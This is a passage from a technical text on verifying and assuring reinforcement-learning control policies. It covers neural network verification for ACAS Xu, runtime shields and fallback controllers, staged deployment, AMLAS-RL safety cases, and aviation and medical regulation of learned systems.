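Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex in 2017 to check such networks for all inputs in a given range. Each unit in these networks computes *z*, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would be a linear function and the check would be easy. But 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex works with linear constraints and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, which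 in practice avoids most of the combinations.

One property is that the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks they tested. Another property is that if the previous advisory was a weak left turn and the aircraft are far apart vertically, the network should either continue the turn or end the advisory. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. A few checks ran out of time.

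*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes exact methods like this one from faster methods that calculate bounds on the outputs. Suppose a network takes an input *x* between 0 and 1 and subtracts one copy of it from another, so the output is always 0. A method that tracks only the range of each unit uses the range 0 to 1 for both copies and calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1. If outputs above 0.3 are unsafe, that range is too wide to show whether the network is safe.

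Splitting the range of *x* into four equal parts narrows the calculated output to between −0.25 and 0.25 in each part, which proves safety. With five inputs, splitting each range into four gives 4⁵ = 1,024 parts. This kind of method is sound because it never classifies an unsafe network as safe. It is also complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

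### Why safe-looking decisions can still end in a collision

The Reluplex properties apply to single decisions. Suppose the intruder is straight ahead and a network alternates every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property at every step. But each turn cancels the one before, and the aircraft flies almost straight ahead into the intruder.

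To rule this out, the analysis has to include the aircraft's motion and follow the consequences of each advisory. Marzari and colleagues call this multi-step verification. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran did it for the early ACAS Xu networks in 2022. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that every state in a cell led to the same advisory. Then they worked backwards from collision states, calculating which earlier states could lead there under the networks' advisories. If no path back to a possible starting position had remained, the rounded system would have been safe.

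Some paths remained. Rounding alone could have caused them, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the aircraft also collided with the original networks in use, without rounding. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately and an intruder that flies straight.

This result disproves the safety of those prototype networks. It doesn't apply to the original table or to the ACAS Xu standard that followed. It also gives no collision rate, because the method looks for any possible collision, however unlikely. The solvers had proved several sensible properties of the same networks, but none of these ruled out a collision.

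### The present reach of solvers

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark, and many solvers now perform similarly on it. According to Marzari and colleagues, solvers differ more on tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, where methods that calculate output limits outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. All the policies in their comparison were fully connected networks, which are simpler than those used to process camera images.

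Some newer methods map the whole region of inputs for which a policy makes an unsafe decision, instead of giving one counterexample. The table shows how much of that region three methods found in two tasks. One task is a simplified vertical collision-avoidance system, and in the other, Dubin's rejoin, one aircraft joins another in formation.

| Method | Vertical collision avoidance | Dubin's rejoin |
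|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 100% in 6,352 seconds | No result given |
| PREMAP | 90.8% in 12.8 seconds | 78.7% in 656 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% in 0.3 seconds | 90.1% in 66 seconds |

PREMAP never marks a safe input as unsafe, while RF-ProVe allows an error of at most 0.3% in these tasks. Both methods are fast, but they miss 9% or more of the unsafe region. Their maps are still good enough to show a designer where to collect more training data. However, if an engineer used such a map to block unsafe decisions, the system would allow every unsafe decision in the part of the region that the map misses.

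Proofs about whole flights or drives are much less developed. The calculated limits on where the system might be get looser with every step, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for multi-step proofs. Most methods also assume that the designer knows the dynamics or can bound them. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the solver has to consider every internal state that past observations could have produced. Transformers also contain operations that break the piecewise-linear structure many solvers rely on.

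Designers today can therefore realistically prove that a small network never chooses a specified action within a specified range of inputs, but not that a large camera-based policy never causes a collision.

### Approval and service

Regulators approved ACAS Xa mainly on the basis of its standards and simulations. In *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), a consultation on new rules, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted EUROCONTROL's finding that ACAS Xa was safer overall, but considered the benefit limited because the risk was already very low. (For example, cutting a risk of 1 in 10 million by 20% lowers it by only 1 in 50 million.) EASA rejected a requirement to refit the whole fleet because the cost would be too high for a minor gain in safety. In *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), it also rejected a request to require ACAS Xa only on new aircraft, and described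 the system's main advantage as operational, since fewer advisories mean fewer disrupted flights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) followed this advice. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers must have either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The regulation took effect in March 2025. Its equipment requirement excludes unmanned aircraft, so it doesn't establish whether ACAS Xu is acceptable. It also doesn't allow ACAS Xo, a variant with special modes for operations such as parallel approaches, which EASA had not yet assessed for European airspace.

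In the United States, the FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa, TSO-C219, took effect in February 2020, and the operating rules allow airlines to use the system. According to Maggard, by September 2023 the FAA had certified no equipment under that standard and no manufacturer had applied. A revised standard was under review. The FAA had already stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. Under TSO-C219, a missing or incorrect resolution advisory is a hazardous failure, and a false one is a major failure. Missing advisories can include those that come too late.

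No fleet had ACAS Xa in May 2023, when EASA published its proposal. Trade press reports from May 2026 say that the system is now flying. Experience in service could reveal tracking faults and pilot behaviour that the simulations left out, and EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its operational life. But near mid-air collisions are so rare that directly confirming the predicted safety gain will probably take many years of flights.

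## Limiting a policy in operation and making the case for its use

Tests and proofs miss some failures, so designers add safeguards that act while the policy runs. A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule, and a fallback controller takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. Whoever approves the system then needs a safety case, which uses evidence and structured argument to show that the policy and its safeguards are acceptably safe for a stated use.

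### Computing which actions a shield permits

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and once a second it either keeps its speed or brakes. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. It covers 20 metres in a second, so it can keep its speed for another second only if at least 60 metres remain. At 59 metres, a shield replaces "keep speed" with "brake", no matter how high the policy's value for "keep speed" is.

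When the states can be listed in a table, the designer first marks every harmful state. A program then marks each state in which every action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if all its possible next states are unmarked. This calculation needs a model of which next states are possible, but it doesn't use rewards or action values. A correct shield can therefore keep a policy safe even if the policy's values are badly wrong.

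The strict rule doesn't work where every useful action carries some risk. At the junction, even proceeding on a clear road causes a collision in 0.1% of cases, so the car would wait for ever. The designer can instead limit the probability of harm, but needs transition probabilities to calculate it. A limit of 0.5% lets the car proceed when the road is clear, but not when another car is approaching (5%) or a hedge hides part of the road (0.9%). The overestimate that made the car proceed at the hedge would then do no harm, provided the shield's model includes the hedge.

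### A limit that adapts during a run

A limit on each decision doesn't limit the total. A car that made 1,000 crossings, each with a 0.5% risk, would have a 99% chance of at least one collision. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts from a budget for the whole run. The budget counts a safety cost, which rises as the car gets too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. Before each action, the shield computes

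$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}\times g_t$$

*B* is the budget, *C*ₜ the cost so far and *T* the number of steps in the run. The factor *g*ₜ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. The formula here omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the proposed action's predicted cost exceeds the threshold τₜ, the shield substitutes a safer action.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on a DQN policy in four simulated driving tasks, each with steady traffic and with three degrees of change. The shield reduced the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The same network ran with and without the shield, so a difference in training can't explain the result. But in the merging task under the strongest changes, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. The standard deviation there was 0.083 without the shield, so this smaller drop may be due to chance.

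Tomashevskiy lists several limitations: simulated driving, short training, few random seeds, simple measures of traffic, and the assumption that an acceptable fallback action always exists. Some of the reported standard deviations are also probably wrong. For the merging task, the paper gives the same standard deviations, to three decimal places, for the collision rate, a measure of near misses and the distance to other vehicles, which are different quantities.

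The limit tightens only if *g*ₜ falls or an action costs more than the limit, although Tomashevskiy describes it as tightening when the car has used up part of its budget. An action that passes the test uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share for each later step can't shrink. With a budget of 1, 100 steps and *g*ₜ = 1, the limit starts at 0.01. If the car incurs no cost, the limit rises to 0.02 after 50 steps and to 1 on the last step, when a single action may use the whole budget.

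### How a shield fails and what else it changes

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the lorry, a shield designed for a dry road lets the car keep its speed for another second, and the car hits the lorry at about 13 m/s. A shield that uses the same camera as the policy is also subject to the same errors, so if the lorry is missing from the image, both treat the road as clear. If a load falls onto the road 30 metres ahead, no action avoids it, so the designer has to specify what the shield does when it has ruled out every action.

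Even a correct shield changes the states that the policy visits. Suppose a car learned in simulation to overtake slow lorries, and the shield on the real car blocks most overtaking. The car spends long periods close behind lorries, which rarely happened in training, so its value estimates there are likely to be inaccurate. Tests without the shield don't cover this situation, so the tester has to run the policy and the shield together.

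Tomashevskiy gives an upper bound on how much shielding can change the policy's value:

$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step, and Δ is the largest difference in immediate reward between the proposed action and its replacement. The proof compares these rewards at the same states, so it leaves out the effect on later states. Suppose a blocked turn and its replacement both earn 0 now, but the replacement leads onto a road where every later step earns 1 point less. Then Δ and the bound are both 0, but with γ = 0.99 each such intervention lowers the discounted return by 99 points.

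Training with the shield switched on exposes the policy to the states it will encounter in operation. The maximum in the Q-learning target should then cover only permitted actions, because the car will take no others. But the policy never experiences the results of blocked actions, so it may not learn to avoid them, which matters if the shield fails.

### Fallback controllers and alarms

A fallback controller should be simple enough to analyse. In a car it might slow down and stop in its lane, and in a hospital it is usually the doctors' ordinary practice. It has to work from the states in which it takes over, so its tests should start there rather than in normal operation. The alarm also has to leave enough time for the handover. If a driver needs five seconds to take over at 20 metres per second, the car travels 100 metres before the driver takes over and another 40 while stopping, so an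 alarm 100 metres before a stationary lorry comes too late.

One common alarm compares the current input with the training data and goes off if the difference is too large. False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose one decision in 100,000 involves an unfamiliar state, and the detector flags 90% of these but also 0.1% of familiar states. In 100,000 decisions, or about 28 hours at one a second, it produces about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones. A supervisor will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The detector can also miss unusual combinations if it checks each measurement separately, since a speed of 100 km/h and a gap of 5 metres are both ordinary on their own. A familiar input can also be unsafe, because ice can look like a dry road.

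Another alarm compares predicted values with observed returns, as a rollout test does, but during operation. If the returns stay below the predictions on average, the values were too high or conditions have changed. This works for frequent events such as delays, but it is slow to detect changes in rare harm. If the collision rate on a clear road doubles to 0.2%, the true value of proceeding falls from 9 to 8. Because returns vary widely, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate needs roughly 8,000 crossings for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and about 16 of those crossings would end in a collision. Near misses, hard braking and shield interventions are more common, so a change in their frequency can be detected sooner.

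### From shadow mode to independent action

Designers can introduce a policy in stages, so that it gains authority only as the evidence grows.

| Stage | What the policy does | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Receives live data but has no influence | A frozen version, tested data connections, and value and failure estimates from simulation or records |
| Advice | Makes recommendations to a person who decides | Shadow results that show no excess of hazardous recommendations in any important group, and enough time for the person to judge each one |
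| Supervised action | Acts unless a person intervenes | Results from the advice stage, tests of the shield and fallback controller, and measured takeover times |
| Independent action | Acts without a supervisor | An upper limit on the failure rate of the whole system, alarms tested with deliberate faults, and an analysis of every earlier intervention |

The AI Clinician's bedside studies are still at the start of this sequence. In shadow mode, every state results from people's decisions, so a policy can look safe and still lead the system into unsafe states once it starts acting.

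A policy's good results under supervision may be due largely to the supervisor. If a person catches 19 of every 20 dangerous errors and the supervised system has one accident in 100,000 hours, the policy alone would have about one in 5,000 hours. Testers should therefore replay each intervention in a simulator to find out what would have happened without it.

### AMLAS-RL on a wheeled vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the safety case for a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, and illustrates the six stages of AMLAS-RL with a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle.

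Stage 1 defines the scope and safety requirements. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching the goal before its energy runs out at 250 steps. It must spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, because a hazard review found that longer exposure could damage the goods. It may collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

In Stage 2, these become requirements for the learned component, and they stay the same because the policy has complete control of the vehicle. The team notes that avoiding zones and collisions can conflict with reaching the goal, which the designers of the reward function need to know.

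Stage 3 normally specifies datasets, but a reinforcement learner produces its own data. AMLAS-RL therefore calls for a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating domain. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers have no access to it, so they can't tune the policy to the final tests.

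In stage 4 the developers train the policy, here with an actor-critic method, and record their design choices. The reward function gives points for getting closer to the goal and is meant to penalise unsafe zones and collisions. The policy met all three requirements in 1,000 internal trials and went to the verification team.

In stage 5, the independent verification, the team ran 500 missions with random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also built a Markov chain from 5,000 further trials and used a program to calculate its probabilities.

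| Requirement | Internal test | Random positions | Start near obstacle | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. Averages over random positions had hidden the problem, which is a good reason to run targeted tests.

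The passing results are weak evidence that the policy meets its requirements for mission success and time in unsafe zones. The policy succeeded in 60.8% of 500 missions, but the 95% lower limit on the success rate is about 57%, so the test doesn't show that the rate is at least 60%. Nor does a result of 57.6% in 250 missions show that the rate is below 60%. Each mission is allowed at most 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team compared this limit with an average across missions. An average of 15.5 steps could mean that half the missions spend no time in unsafe zones and half spend 31 steps there. The collision requirement has better support, with a 95% upper limit on the collision rate of about 7% for random positions, though about 11% near the obstacle.

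The Markov chain records only the vehicle's status, its energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. It therefore treats a vehicle driving towards the obstacle the same as one driving away, and its exact probabilities apply only to this simplified model.

The published formulas contain errors too. As printed, the reward function subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn 10 points. The conditions for the Markov chain require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and to reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported behaviour suggests these are misprints, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check the code as well as the document.

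In stage 6, the team tests the policy within the complete delivery system and logs the sequences of states that lead to errors. The vehicle had failed stage 5, so this part of the example is hypothetical. If the log showed that a particular action led to a crash, the team could add a shield that replaces that action.

None of the three requirements concerns value accuracy, and the team never compared the critic's estimates with actual returns. The safety case doesn't need that comparison because it uses outcomes directly, but it would if an alarm relied on the critic.

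### An assurance case for an air traffic control agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* proposes such an alarm. Its agent comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en-route air traffic control in the UK. The agent learned in a simulation of the London area that draws on data from more than 20 million flights. It recommends turns and altitude changes that keep aircraft apart and close to their planned routes.

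The document is a teaching case about a plausible future trial in which a controller would see the agent's recommendations and accept, change or reject them. Its central claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers, engineers and regulators. This is different from claiming that the agent is safe, because an engineer might be able to explain why an agent recommended a dangerous turn.

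Four lines of argument support the claim. In the first, engineers would analyse how each part of the reward function shapes the agent's behaviour. In the second, simulation trials would test whether explanations help or distract controllers. In the third, monitors would detect unfamiliar traffic and prompt closer supervision or a return to manual control. The fourth covers responsibilities, records and the authority to stop the trial. The case includes suggested evidence for each argument but no results. According to the case, the agent has completed an assessment adapted from NATS's controller training, but a later question is whether that assessment should apply to the agent at all.

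The accuracy of value estimates matters in one part of the case, a possible warning to the controller. The agent's critic estimates future reward from the current traffic situation, and a sudden drop in that estimate could serve as the warning. According to the case, a low value doesn't mean the agent will fail, and the signal "would need empirical validation". High values need checking just as much. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost, and a critic could be equally wrong in unfamiliar traffic. Engineers could test the signal by recording the values before each loss of separation and comparing them with values in ordinary traffic.

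The case also covers two dangers that would remain even if the values were accurate. The first is that a gap in radar data could make the recommendations unreliable without any obvious sign, though checking the age of each measurement would catch some of these faults. The second is that controllers who mainly monitor a system gradually lose the awareness of traffic they need to intervene, and reading explanations takes up some of the attention they need to maintain it.

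### What authorities ask for

Regulators approved ACAS Xa, whose table comes from a calculation rather than trial and error. The European aviation rules for learned policies are still proposals. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. It sets out objectives but is not definitive guidance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives include measurable limits on how well a model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operating domain, including rare cases. Statistical tests alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite test set covers every input.

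In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A second proposal is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards these more specific requirements.

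Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes the general approach. Nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, so the applicant declares the conditions the system can handle and justifies its training data or scenarios. If no person supervises in real time, an independent oversight system can do so instead. Shadow operation can provide experience before full use.

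In September, EASA (2026) suggested more concrete questions to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities: whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the human role is realistic, and how the operator will detect deteriorating performance. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still in preparation when EASA published Issue 02. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document from the UK CAA, states that the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

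In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical software that changes after approval. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new submission. For example, a hospital supplier could retrain a dosing policy on new records under the plan, but using the policy for a different disease would normally need a new submission.

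The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. It sets no numerical limit on value error. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. In aviation, the requirements take effect through EASA's rules.

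### Four claims and what would refute them

A safety case should make separate claims about the value estimates, the ranking of actions, the failure rate and the safeguards. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the designer should decide before testing which result would refute it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The values are accurate | Rollouts of the frozen policy with its shield, from states across the operating domain, with errors reported by region and training run | Average returns in any region differ from the predictions by more than the stated tolerance plus sampling error |
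| The ranking is right | Rollouts from the same states that begin with each available action, or a randomised comparison | A rejected action reliably does better than the chosen one by more than the tolerated loss |
| Failures are rare | Fresh runs under the stated conditions, planned in advance, with an upper confidence limit below the target rate | The lower confidence limit is above the target (if only the upper limit is above it, the claim remains unproven) |
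| The limits are effective | A proof or exhaustive check of the shield's rule, measurements that support its model, and fallback tests from the worst states in which it must take over | The complete system causes the harm that the limits should prevent, or real conditions in the operating domain fall outside the shield's model |
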